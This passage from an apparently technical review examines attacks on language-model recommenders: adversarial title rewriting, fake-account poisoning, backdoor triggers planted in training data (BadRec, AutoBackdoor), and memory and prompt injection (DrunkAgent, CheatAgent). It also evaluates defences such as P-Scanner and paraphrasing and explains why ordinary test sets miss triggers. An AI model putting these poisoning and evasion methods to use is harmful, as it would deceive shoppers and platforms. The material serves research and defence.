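Zhang and colleagues also attacked the fine-tuned RecFormer with four versions of an older method, in which fake accounts rate the target highly. On sports goods, these attacks changed exposure from 0.289% to between 0.283% and 0.299%, whereas TextFooler raised it to 1.07%. In the data on toys, increasing the number of fake accounts from 100 to 1,000 raised exposure only from 0.434% to 0.481%. With 1,000 fake accounts, overall NDCG@10 was 7% lower than with none, which could alert the platform.

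The effects on the other models were less consistent. One method raised CoLLM's average probability for the target toys from 0.384 to 0.496, more than half of TextFooler's gain. Another raised TALLRec's probability for beauty products from 0.057 to 0.085 but lowered it for toys from 0.555 to 0.365.

The test may also understate what fake accounts can do. The main comparison on toys used 100 accounts and about 1,190 target toys. If the same accounts had to promote all the targets, each toy received little support. A seller would concentrate the accounts on one or two products.

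### A rewriting defence fixes typos but misses synonyms

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple defence in which GPT-3.5 corrected possible grammar, spelling and word-substitution errors in each title. The table compares the average exposure on zero-shot RecFormer before and after this correction. The last column gives the range over the three categories, calculated from these exposures.

| Attack | Change to the title | Sports, attacked → corrected | Beauty, attacked → corrected | Share of the gain removed |
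|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Typos | 1.49% → 0.35% | 2.13% → 0.59% | 90–94% |
| PuncAttack | Punctuation | 1.14% → 0.40% | 1.65% → 0.60% | 77–88% |
| TextFooler | Similar words | 1.55% → 1.51% | 2.84% → 2.01% | 3–35% |
| BertAttack | Words that fit the context | 1.37% → 1.07% | 2.71% → 2.04% | 24–29% |

The defence restored "Little ePople" to "Little People" and brought the toy's exposure back to 1.1%. It changed the version with "Inhabitants" to "Surprising Audible Comic Park: Little Inhabitants", which still had an exposure of 5.9%. "Inhabitants" is spelled correctly, so nothing in the title shows that it replaced another word.

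A platform could keep the original wording and check edits against it, but this would not help with a new product whose first title is already manipulated. Other defences try to detect such titles instead of correcting them. *GuardAgent* (2026) gives a language model examples of malicious titles and a set of detection rules, and updates the rules by comparing manipulated titles with their harmless versions. It also tries to exclude generic marketing language from the warning signs, because honest sellers use it too. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes another method, which splits an item's text in two and asks a language model whether someone has maliciously rewritten part of it.

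### Training a model to write descriptions that rank well

Product descriptions give an attacker more room than titles. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained a language model to write descriptions that a recommender ranks highly. They first fine-tuned it on descriptions from the shop so that it learned the usual style. They then added a loss that, for each user and target item, equals

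max(0, highest score for any item − target's score + margin)

If a user's top item scores 4.80, the target scores 4.20 and the margin is 0.01, the loss is 0.61. This loss falls as the target approaches the top of the list. The ordinary text-generation loss still applies to keep the descriptions fluent, and the recommender's own weights do not change.

The four recommenders in the study used numerical representations of the descriptions as one input among several. They were not fine-tuned language models, so the results show the risk of relying on item text more generally. The table gives the average rank of target books, where a lower number is better for the seller. The writing model in the second and third columns is OPT, with 350 million parameters. In the third column, the attacker cannot see inside the recommender and trains OPT against an imitation of it.

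| Recommender | Original | OPT, full access | OPT, no access | Plain rewriting by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 | 579.4 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 | 522.8 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 | 542.6 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 | 549.7 |

A randomly chosen book would rank about 5,000th in the full catalogue of 10,000, so these ranks probably come from a smaller pool of about 1,100 candidates. The gains on HybridMF and UniSRec are still large. With full access, the targets' share of top-20 places on HybridMF rose from 11% to 56%.

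GPT-4 writes much better than OPT, but its plain rewrites changed the books' ranks much less and made them worse on HybridMF. This matches the mixed results Zhang and colleagues got with GPT-3.5's titles. Good writing does little to raise an item's rank unless the attacker also knows something about what the recommender ranks highly. Examples can provide some of this information. When Oh and colleagues showed Llama 2 a few descriptions from the specially trained model, its rewrites reached an average rank of 433.0 on UniSRec, better than OPT without access.

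FDSA and AMR were harder to manipulate. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because FDSA relies more on item IDs than on text, and AMR was trained on deliberately disturbed text features. They did not test either explanation by changing that property alone.

In the study's small human check, five readers each saw 20 sets of three descriptions and chose the most realistic one. The attack text was often convincing. Readers chose it 32 times, and chose text from the older GPT-2 model nine times. If they made a choice every time, they chose the original the other 59 times.

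Some of the rewrites were also false. One confused a book's author with its main character and described the book as being about the author's journey. Oh and colleagues argue that such errors matter less to an attacker, who wants a higher rank. For a shopper, though, an invented fact is worse than an odd synonym. The recommender may also be responding correctly to the false claims in the text.

### When the attacker does not know the prompt

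*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows neither the model nor the wording of its prompt. The attacker sees 20% of the users' interactions, can make a limited number of queries, and controls fake accounts equal to 2% of the user base. The victim is a three-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA and plain SFT, and it closely resembles the recommenders in which Wang and colleagues measured context bias.

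The attack, called PUDA, starts by guessing the prompt. GPT-4o proposes instructions that could connect observed histories to next purchases. The attacker scores these proposals, then combines and varies the best ones until the scores stop improving. The attacker then uses the best prompt to train a smaller, one-billion-parameter imitation of the victim on the visible data and on the victim's answers to slightly altered histories.

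The attacker uses this imitation to identify items the victim is likely to recommend often. GPT-4o then rewrites the target's title to resemble the titles of those items and of popular ones. The imitation also helps to generate histories for the fake accounts. Each history starts with a popular item, and the attack adds items that keep the sequence similar to real users' behaviour. The developer then unknowingly trains on these histories.

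Zhao and colleagues promoted five of the least popular items in each dataset. The table shows Hit@50 as a percentage, counting only the target items as correct.

| Attack | Amazon beauty products | Goodreads books | Steam games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0843 |
| TextFooler | 0.0159 | 0.0587 | 0.1055 |
| TextFooler and random fake accounts | 0.0238 | 0.0563 | 0.1160 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.0318 | 0.0187 | 0.1266 |
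| DeepWordBug and random fake accounts | 0.0450 | 0.0375 | 0.1300 |
| PUDA | 0.0927 | 0.0657 | 0.1635 |

PUDA nearly tripled the hit rate on beauty products and almost doubled it on games. On books, it only matched the 0.0657% hit rate of PuncAttack, which inserts punctuation and uses no fake accounts.

If each hit represents one user, PUDA raised the number of users who saw a target beauty product in their top 50 from about 13 to about 37, out of 40,226. The attacker needed about 800 fake accounts to do this. For items this unpopular, the relative gain is large but the practical effect is small, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that these recommenders remain highly vulnerable.

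Changing the title alone worked much less well here than in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and TextFooler even halved the hit rate on beauty products. This may be because the targets were extremely unpopular, because the recommender was a different model, or because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the victim model again on data containing the edited titles. Their results therefore combine the effect of showing the model a new title with the effect of training on it, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the text only after training. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

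The two studies also seem to disagree about fake accounts. Zhao and colleagues found that accounts with carefully generated histories made TextFooler and DeepWordBug more effective on all three datasets. They had 160 accounts for each target beauty product, while Zhang and colleagues had far fewer accounts than targets in their main comparison on toys. But the main results do not include fake accounts with unedited titles, so they cannot show the effect of the accounts alone.

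*AlignPoison* (2026) uses a more targeted kind of poisoning, which plants an association between a chosen item in the user's history and the product to promote. In one example, a metal clamp was not in the clean model's top 50, but it ranked first for the same history after an attack with a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

PUDA's rewrites also show how hard it can be to distinguish manipulation from ordinary marketing. PUDA changed "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The new title is more useful to shoppers if the pencil is long-wearing and weighs 0.04 ounces, but otherwise the seller has lied. A filter that only measures how similar the two titles are cannot be used to check whether the added details are true.

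### Changing the user's history

An attacker can alter a user's history by renaming an item in it. Any other change to the history requires access to the user's account or to the prompt that the platform builds, so such attacks are less realistic than editing a title.

*CheatAgent* (2025) inserts new tokens into the prompt beside the most influential existing ones, which it finds by masking, as Wang and colleagues did to measure attribution. A second language model generates the new tokens and improves them based on the results. An attacker can therefore also use a model's attribution scores to choose where to insert text.

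According to Zhao and colleagues, CheatAgent is designed to make recommendations worse in general. Promoting a chosen item may be harder. Yin and colleagues found almost no correlation between how strongly an event in the history affected the output and whether it helped the correct item. A change beside an influential token may therefore disrupt the recommendations without moving a particular product up the list.

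In the experiments described earlier, shuffling a history, deleting one event or swapping in a similar user's history changed accuracy only slightly, but none of these changes came from an attacker.

Those results do not prove the recommendations are stable. Hit@10 can stay the same while most of the list changes, and an attacker who adds carefully chosen text could cause much larger changes.

Altered text can have a longer-lasting effect on recommenders that keep a written memory of each user. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes DrunkAgent, an attack that hides text in an item's description to influence what the system stores in memory. The system may then keep favouring the target item in later sessions.

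### Changing what the user says

Conversational recommender systems take the user's latest answer as part of their input, and small changes to that answer can reveal what the system has understood. *Evaluating the Robustness of Conversational Recommender Systems by Adversarial Examples* (Montazeralghaem and Allan, 2023) tested three systems, ReDial, KBRD and KGSF, on two collections of dialogues. None of these older systems is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned for recommendation.

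Two of the changes should not have affected the recommendation. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other added a general sentence about the genre the user wanted and a statement that the user disliked a film from another genre. The remaining two should have changed the recommendation, because they reversed the user's answer or added a contradictory sentence. The table shows how often the top recommendation on the OpenDialKG dialogues matched the original correct answer.

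| Change to the user's answer | KBRD | KGSF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| Synonyms | 21.4% | 20.9% |
| Added details | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Reversed meaning | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| Added contradiction | 24.1% | 22.3% |

The added details cut accuracy by about half for KBRD and by 61% for KGSF. In the paper's example, the user likes horror films and dislikes action films such as "The Fast and Furious", but the system recommends that film anyway, apparently because it treats any mention of a film as a sign of interest. The effect was weaker on the other collection, also called ReDial, where the share of cases with the correct film in the top ten fell from about 18% to 16% for both systems.

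Reversing the user's meaning barely changed the recommendations. When the user says "I do not like The Exorcist" instead of "I do like The Exorcist", the system in the paper's example still recommends "The Last Exorcism". A system that processed the meaning of the answer should have changed its recommendation more often.

This is clearer evidence of a shortcut than most title attacks provide, because the cue (a film's name) and the intended signal (the user's opinion of it) now support different recommendations. It fits He and colleagues' earlier finding that systems of this kind gained credit for repeating titles from the conversation.

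The changes were automatic, so some altered answers may have been unnatural or ambiguous. The original film may also still be a reasonable recommendation if the rest of the conversation supports it. Average accuracy does not show how many recommendations changed, particularly when more than three-quarters of the top recommendations were wrong before the changes.

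## What happens when the cue is planted in the training data?

A seller who rewrites a title has to search for words that happen to raise the item's score on a finished model. An attacker who can alter the fine-tuning data can instead choose the words first and have the model learn to respond to them during training. Because the attacker creates this shortcut, the attack's success does not show that rewritten titles work by exploiting shortcuts learned from ordinary purchase records.

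### One date in a film review

The most detailed experiments are on text classification, not recommendation. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates such as "2014-09-25" into the training texts of one class and then fine-tuned models with LoRA. In one experiment, they put a date in every film review of the chosen class and in none of the other class. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews and counted the predictions for each class.

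| Fine-tuning data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The two altered models assigned the planted label 98.7% and 98.0% of the time. In training, the date had predicted the label perfectly, like the marker that Sun and Troitskii put on negative reviews. Anyone who knew this could get the planted label for almost any review by adding a date.

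In most of the experiments in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), different texts received different dates, so the models learned to respond to dates in general rather than to an exact date.

### Marking only part of a class

The researchers also marked 25%, 50% or 75% of the chosen class. Suppose there are two classes of equal size and half the reviews in one class contain dates. A date still guarantees that a review belongs to that class, but the absence of a date is only weak evidence that it belongs to the other, since a third of the undated reviews come from the class with dates. Three-quarters of the training reviews have no date, and the model has to learn to classify those from their text.

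Mateos Salles and colleagues measured reliance on the cue by subtracting accuracy on a clean test set from accuracy on a marked one, in which the cue appeared as it had in training. They call the difference "accuracy degradation", but it measures how much the cue raises accuracy. When half the reviews in the chosen class contained one date as the cue, accuracy on the clean test set stayed mostly flat as LoRA rank increased, while accuracy on the marked set rose sharply. The gap was largest when at least half of the class contained the cue.

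Some of that increase is built into the measure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the K classes. If a share s of one class carries the cue, marking the test set can change only those predictions, so

largest possible gap = s / K

When half of one class is marked, the gap between accuracy with and without the cue can be at most 25 percentage points for two classes, 10 for five and 1.8 for 28. The smallest model had a gap of about 10 points on a quiz with five possible answers and up to 20 on film reviews. The quiz gap is smaller, but it is the maximum for five classes, because the model got practically all of the marked questions right with the cue and wrong without it.

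A few unmarked examples can make a large difference. In a later experiment on images, Mateos Salles put a coloured patch on pictures from one of ten classes. When 75% of that class had the patch, the gap was at most 0.4 points out of a possible 7.5. When all of it did, the gap reached its limit of 10. In the 75% case, the unmarked pictures were apparently enough for the model to learn what the class looked like.

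### The effect of LoRA rank

The next table gives the gap in percentage points for a 335-million-parameter model on film reviews, again with half of one class marked. Light injection adds one item to each marked review, and heavy injection adds items equal to 10% of the review's tokens.

| Injection | Inserted text | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Country names | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
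| Light | HTML tags | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Light | Dates | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Heavy | Country names | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Heavy | HTML tags | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Heavy | Dates | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

A higher rank made the model rely more on the cue when the cue was a single country name or HTML tag, but less when injection was heavy. Dates were an exception, because their gap shrank with rank in both conditions. Heavy injection had other exceptions, such as the smallest model on financial texts, whose gap rose from zero at rank 1 to 5.89 points at rank 64.

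Mateos Salles's tentative explanation is that an inserted token shifts the model's internal representation in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 update can capture, while judging a review takes several directions. On this account, the cue no longer explains all the training data under heavy injection, so a higher-rank update uses its extra capacity for the reviews themselves. But half of the class carries the cue under both heavy and light injection, so the cue leaves just as much of the data unexplained in either condition.

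Short training may explain more of the reversal. Within 500 training steps, a rank-1 update may not learn to detect a single country name in a long review, whereas repeated names are easy to detect at any rank. The rank-1 model may also still judge reviews poorly, which leaves more errors for the cue to correct. Results for the smallest model under heavy injection fit this explanation. Between 500 and 30,000 steps, its gap fell from 20.14 to 5.27 points at rank 1, and from 6.97 to 4.34 at rank 64. Longer training removed most of the difference between the ranks, but the model still relied on the cue to some extent.

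Larger models were not reliably less affected by the cue. Under heavy injection on film reviews, the gap was below 1 point for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters but 12.3 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion. Llama's small gap does not prove that it is robust, because a helpful cue can barely improve a model that already classifies nearly all reviews correctly. For such a model, only a cue attached to the wrong class would show how far the model follows it.

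The paper's title attributes the problem to LoRA, but training all the weights did not solve it. On film reviews, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a gap of 6.23 points with full fine-tuning, compared with at most 1.38 with LoRA under heavy injection. For OpenELM-3B, the gap was 14.79 points with full fine-tuning, compared with at most 8.64 with LoRA under heavy injection.

### Cleaning the training text

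A developer who suspects planted tokens could check how the model distributes its attention. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that attention was more concentrated in marked reviews. They measured this with entropy, which is lower when attention falls on fewer tokens. It was 6.90 in one marked review and 7.60 in an unmarked one. They suggest investigating a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's. But they tried this only on their smallest model, and the published examples compare different reviews of different lengths. The method also compares two classes, while a recommender may have thousands of possible answers.

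Another option is to have a language model paraphrase the training texts, in the hope that it drops anything that does not belong. On short film reviews, this lowered the rate of successful manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. The true benefit may be larger, because the measure seems to count every review that is mislabelled after the token is added, and the classifier mislabelled about 20% of ordinary reviews. The rate also hardly changed with the share of planted tokens that survived paraphrasing, which ranged from 3% to 21%.

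Names were harder to remove than dates or HTML tags, because a paraphraser can work them into the meaning of the sentence. One model turned "effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" into a comment on a biographical film about Argentina. In the eight combinations of dataset, paraphraser and planted words where paraphrasing removed the least, at least 75% of the planted words remained. In those combinations, adding the word for the opposite class changed 62% to 85% of predictions. Grammar-correction tools were less effective than paraphrasing, leaving roughly 70% to 95% of the planted words in place.

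Product titles are full of names and numbers, so a planted brand name or model number would look even more like real content. GPT-3.5's corrections left "Little Inhabitants" in place because it also looked like real content.

### A trigger in a recommender's training data

Mateos Salles designed the date experiments to study shortcuts. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) uses the same mechanism to attack two language-model recommenders by planting a backdoor. The attack, BadRec, adds a trigger to the titles of several items and creates fake users who choose those items. The fake users' histories are either random items or copied from real users. The training examples therefore pair many unrelated histories with the same trigger, which teaches the model to recommend any item that has the trigger, whatever the user likes.

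The triggers were the character code "U+0D2E", the word "Ethereal" and the sentence "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace". The researchers placed each one at the end of the title or at a random position in it. Fake examples made up 1% of the training data for LLaRA, which had to choose one item from a list of candidates in the prompt. To test the backdoor, they added the trigger to a random candidate and recorded whether LLaRA chose it. The table shows the range across the three triggers and two positions.

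| Dataset | Hit@1, clean training | Hit@1, poisoned training | Triggered item chosen, clean training | Triggered item chosen, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 0.475 | 0.467–0.521 | 0.8–7.4% | 98.4–100% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.411 | 0.432–0.474 | 0–1.1% | 95.7–100% |
| Steam | 0.405 | 0.429–0.474 | 1.2–3.0% | 99.4–99.7% |

The model trained on clean data rarely chose the triggered item, so the preference for the trigger was learned from the training data in which it was planted. The title attacks, by contrast, exploit weaknesses already present in the model.

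Hit@1 on ordinary inputs was higher after poisoning in 17 of the 18 comparisons. False purchases are unlikely to make recommendations better, and differences between training runs may account for some of the increase. The LastFM and MovieLens test sets also appear to be tiny, since their scores change in steps of 1/122 and 1/95, so one extra hit adds about a percentage point. These results rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one.

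For TALLRec, the researchers used 16 training examples and poisoned only one. They counted the attack as a success if adding the trigger changed the answer from "No" to "Yes", and the success rate was again close to 100% in most cases. One example in 16 is a much larger share than 1%, so this result is better evidence about training on very little data than about large shops.

### Why ordinary test data do not reveal the trigger

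A developer normally checks a model on held-out data. If a share q of the test cases contains the trigger, the result is

average accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without trigger + q × accuracy with trigger

If no test case contains the trigger, q is zero and the second term disappears. The model could then make the same wrong recommendation every time the trigger appears, and the score would not change. Even if one test case in 10,000 contains the trigger and accuracy on those cases falls from 0.5 to zero, average accuracy drops by only 0.00005.

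A developer who keeps the model with the higher test score may even keep one with a backdoor. Suppose the developer splits the data into training and test sets after the attack, so that fake purchases make up 1% of both. A normal model has a Hit@1 of 0.47 on real users and misses all the fake purchases, for an average of 0.465. A model with the backdoor does equally well on real users and gets all the fake purchases right, for an average of 0.475.

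A backdoor is easier to notice if the attacker marks too much of the training data. In the first date experiment, the absence of a date also predicted the label perfectly. A model that learned this rule would probably give nearly all undated reviews the same label, and its accuracy on clean data would collapse. The backdoor in LLaRA is harder to notice because the model still learns ordinary recommendation from 99% of its training examples.

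A developer could reveal the shortcut by testing possible triggers directly, but would have to guess what they are. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, trying each token in 100 prompts takes 12.8 million prompts, and trying every ordered pair the same way takes more than 1.6 trillion. Without guessing the trigger, the developer can instead change the user's history and investigate any item the model recommends to people with very different histories. Ning and colleagues tested STRIP, a defence based on this idea, but the attack still succeeded between 37% and 85% of the time.

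### How P-Scanner looks for triggers

Ning and colleagues' own defence, P-Scanner, is a language model that checks titles before the recommender uses them. It is fine-tuned to answer "Yes" when a title contains misplaced characters, words or sentences, and the system then removes that item.

The scanner trains on Netflix titles, which do not belong to any of the three test datasets. The researchers insert artificial triggers into some titles and leave others unchanged. At first the triggers are random tokens, which are easy to spot. A second language model then rewrites them to sound more natural, and the share of rewritten triggers grows during training. The second model learns to produce more of the triggers that the scanner gets wrong, and the scanner then trains on these harder examples.

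The table shows how often the attack on LLaRA still succeeded with P-Scanner in place. The first figure in each cell is for triggers at the end of the title and the second for triggers at a random position.

| Trigger | LastFM | MovieLens 1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character code | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.1% |
| Single word | 52% / 30% | 32% / 15% | 25% / 15% |
| Sentence | 8% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 4% / 0% |

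P-Scanner almost completely stopped the character code but often missed "Ethereal", which could easily belong in a real title. Paraphrasing all titles cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 10% for the character code, but only to between 43% and 86% for "Ethereal". Instructing the recommender to pay attention to altered titles left the success rate at about 95% or higher.

The scanner also removes some genuine items. Hit@1 on ordinary inputs fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons with the undefended poisoned model, by up to 9.4 percentage points, although Ning and colleagues say that the scanner maintains recommendation performance. A model that checks for fluent text can treat real titles such as "301, 302" and "Blue in the Face" as abnormal. Without fine-tuning, the scanner was much worse, and in one test on Steam it reduced Hit@1 from 0.465 to 0.107.

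A trigger can be an ordinary phrase. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), a language model learned to recommend a particular brand, such as McDonald's, when a request contained the phrase "fast food". With 100 poisoned examples, or 10% of the data, the attack succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time on three models. These models answered general questions and did not use purchase histories. A scanner looking for misplaced text would have found nothing. The rewritten titles that Zhao and colleagues used in PUDA pose a similar problem because they imitate the titles of other items.

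### Who could plant the trigger?

In the date experiments, the researchers changed no labels, but they knew the labels and marked only texts from one class. A seller controls a product's title but not who buys it. The label in a recommender's training data is the item a user chose next, so putting "Ethereal" in a title creates a backdoor only if users with many different histories also appear to choose the product.

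Fake accounts could supply those choices. If each user contributes one training example, an attacker would need 193 fake users to make up 1% of the data in a shop with 19,124 real users, the size of the Amazon toy dataset, and about 101,000 in a shop with ten million. Fewer might be enough if the attack depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Ning and colleagues tested only one poisoning rate on LLaRA, so their results can't settle this, and experiments on other text tasks have produced conflicting results.

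Ordinary data preparation makes the attack more expensive. The Amazon datasets keep only users and products with at least five interactions, so each fake user would need to make at least five purchases and each triggered product would need at least five buyers. The attack also works only if the platform fine-tunes the model again after the purchases. Removing the trigger from titles may not be a sufficient defense. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an attack on recommenders that don't use a language model, in which the trigger is itself a fake user linked to the target items.

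Ning and colleagues also describe an attacker inside the company. An engineer plants the trigger "5v" during training and sells it to retailers, who add it to their product titles. Companies that outsource training give an outside firm the same opportunity. These attackers can write the training examples themselves and do not need fake accounts. Their access is therefore more realistic than a seller's, although the attack requires a dishonest employee or contractor.

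Even a perfect backdoor in the final ranking step can promote an item only to users whose candidate lists include it. Ning and colleagues put the triggered item in LLaRA's candidate list before measuring success. In a large shop, a faster system draws up these lists. If it includes the item for only 0.3% of users, a trigger that works every time cannot raise the item's exposure above 0.3% unless it also affects that system.

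## Do added training tasks teach the intended task?

Filters such as P-Scanner check the text before it reaches the recommender. A developer can also change what the model has to learn by adding an auxiliary objective, which is a task or loss term that runs alongside the main recommendation loss:

L = L_main + λ × L_aux

Here λ sets the weight of the added part. Auxiliary tasks usually supply knowledge that a model learns poorly from the main training data, such as which films appeal to the same people. They often make recommendations more accurate, but it is less clear that they reduce a model's reliance on surface cues, because few of the tests include cases where a cue conflicts with what the user wants.

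### Why a second task could weaken a shortcut

A cue that predicts the answers in one task may be useless in another. If a single rule has to cover both tasks, it gives the cue less weight than a rule for the first task alone would. In the two-toy shop, suppose the developer adds an equal number of examples from a second task, in which A and B are each correct half the time and the history still points to the right toy 70% of the time.

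If both tasks share one constant, A is the answer in 65% of all examples, and b falls from 1.386 to ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619. If the model can tell the tasks apart, it can learn a separate constant for each, and the main task's constant stays at 1.386. The second task might also teach the model to extract more from each history, and the last row shows the result if this makes the signal right 85% of the time.

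| Training | b | w | Probability of A if the history points to B | Score on the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 1.386 | 0.847 | 63% | 50% |
| Second task, shared constant | 0.619 | 0.847 | 44% | 70% |
| Second task, separate constants | 1.386 | 0.847 | 63% | 50% |
| Second task improves the signal | 1.386 | 1.735 | 41% | 85% |

Sharing the constant lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% on data like the original training data, because A was the right answer there 80% of the time. With a better signal, the model scores 85% on both tests.

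Separate constants are a realistic risk because developers usually label their tasks. *Architecture is All You Need* (2025) describes a film recommender that learns five tasks, each with its own marker in the prompt. *SIGMA* (2026), a recommender for the online marketplace AliExpress, learns seven tasks with different instructions. The model needs these labels to give the right kind of answer, but they also allow it to keep a shortcut for one task while solving the others properly.

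An added task doesn't help if the same shortcut also solves it. P5, an early multitask recommender, numbered items in the order in which they appeared in users' histories, so the first toy buyer's purchases became items 1 to 7. A model that sees items 1 to 6 can guess 7 from the numbering alone, and more tasks with the same numbering would only reinforce this shortcut. Cao, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used random numbers instead in *Aligning Large Language Models with Recommendation Knowledge*, and report that P5's original results cannot be reproduced when the numbering doesn't leak the answers.

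Text classification provides some direct evidence. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied the word-overlap cue in natural language inference. Only 727 of the 393,000 training examples clearly contradicted the cue, with a second sentence that reused only words from the first but did not follow from it. Pre-trained models learned from these few exceptions. When the researchers removed the examples that most contradicted the cue, most models' accuracy fell nearly to chance on a test designed to make the cue misleading. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop.

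Tu and colleagues then added related datasets to the training, using a shared pre-trained model with a separate output layer for each dataset. They report that adding suitable datasets improved accuracy on the misleading examples without lowering it on ordinary ones, mainly because the model learned more from the exceptions. In a catalogue of 12,000 toys, however, exceptions are common, because most purchases are not of bestsellers. A recommender's main difficulty is probably the weak signal in each purchase history, so an added task would have to strengthen that signal.

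### Film dialogues with added MovieLens tasks

Ram, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation*, tried to supply missing knowledge about films. They fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on the 11,248 film conversations in ReDial and on three further tasks:

- **Sequences:** predict the next film from one to nine films that the same MovieLens user rated highly.
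- **Tags:** name a film that fits one to five tags, such as "drama" or "based on a book".
- **Reviews:** continue a user's review of a film.

The four tasks contributed equally many examples, and each prompt began with a label such as "movielens tags:".

In the ReDial conversations, 6.93% of the films that the four-task model suggested matched the human recommender's, compared with 3.10% for the best earlier system. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added tasks, because it includes no version of T5 fine-tuned on ReDial alone. The measure also counts any film the human recommender mentioned, and the paper describes no step that excludes titles already in the conversation. He et al. showed how much repeating such titles can raise a system's score.

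To isolate each task's effect, Ram and colleagues built four probes covering about 5,000 films. These probes are sets of test prompts, unlike Singh's, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. In the recommendation probe, a user asks for a film like "Zootopia". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to a reply naming the related film "Inside Out" than to the same reply naming "I Am Sam", a film drawn at random from the most popular tenth. Two films count as related if they often occur together in the MovieLens sequences, after correcting for how common each film is.

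The attribute probe prompts for a film with a certain tag, and the prompt in the combination probe includes both a film and a tag. The description probe instead tests whether a fixed piece of review text is more probable after a question about the right film than after a question about a random popular one. Guessing would score 0.5 on every probe.

| Fine-tuning tasks | Recommendation | Attribute | Combination | Description |
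|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.491 | 0.560 | 0.594 |
| ReDial | 0.472 | 0.505 | 0.573 | 0.710 |
| ReDial and sequences | 0.636 | 0.587 | 0.737 | 0.731 |
| ReDial and tags | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.713 |
| ReDial and reviews | 0.477 | 0.509 | 0.583 | 0.776 |
| All four | 0.660 | 0.768 | 0.842 | 0.793 |

Each added task produced the largest gain on the probe closest to it. Compared with training on ReDial alone, adding sequences raised the recommendation score by 16 percentage points, adding tags raised the attribute score by 28, and adding reviews raised the description score by 7. The relative gains range from 9% to 55%, although the paper's abstract gives the upper end as 52%.

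After training on ReDial alone, the model's recommendation score was below both guessing and the untuned model's score. Since the wrong answer is always a popular film, dialogue training may have taught the model to favour popular titles over related ones. The sequence task reversed this, which is better evidence about a shortcut than a rise in ordinary accuracy because popularity and relatedness often lead to different answers on this test.

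The probe can't distinguish weaker reliance on popularity from better knowledge of which films are related. Title length may also affect the result. One could pair each related film with an unrelated one of similar popularity and title length, and separately test whether the model prefers popular films when neither option is related.

The tag task raised the recommendation score by 10 points although it contains no pairs of films. Ram and colleagues suggest that the model uses overlapping tags to recognise related films. Another possible reason is that the task trains the model to produce many different titles, which would reduce its bias toward the few that appear most often in ReDial. Both explanations fit the result of the review task, which does not ask for titles and barely changed the recommendation score.

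When the researchers put the same film pairs into the prompt format of the sequence task, the four-task model scored 0.771 instead of 0.660, so it had learned more about related films than it used in conversation. They suggest that transfer between the tasks may have been incomplete, or that the ReDial recommendations may have introduced a bias. A conventional recommender based on matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each film from the ratings, scored 0.810 on these pairs.

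The researchers built the probes from the data used in the added tasks, so a high score shows that the model can apply associations from that data in a dialogue, but not that it could infer them for new films. The probes also offer only two options at a time, so a model can rank "Inside Out" above "I Am Sam" and still recommend a third film to everyone.

### Masked items and pairs of products

Cao and colleagues took training methods from conventional recommenders and wrote them as prompts for FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that its developers had trained to follow instructions. In the masked-item task, some purchases are missing from a user's history and the model has to fill them in. The masked-token task hides stretches of text, which can cover part of an item's number or title. In the pairwise task, the model chooses between the user's next purchase and a product the user did not buy. This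 imitates Bayesian personalised ranking, whose loss for a user u, a purchased item i and another item j is

−log σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If both items have the same score, the loss is 0.693. If the purchased item is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.127.

The researchers added the tasks one after another, using Amazon toy data. The table shows NDCG@10 for models with 3 billion and 223 million parameters. Retrieval means finding the next purchase in the whole catalogue, and ranking means finding it among 100 candidates.

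| Training tasks | Retrieval, 3 billion | Retrieval, 223 million | Ranking, 3 billion | Ranking, 223 million |
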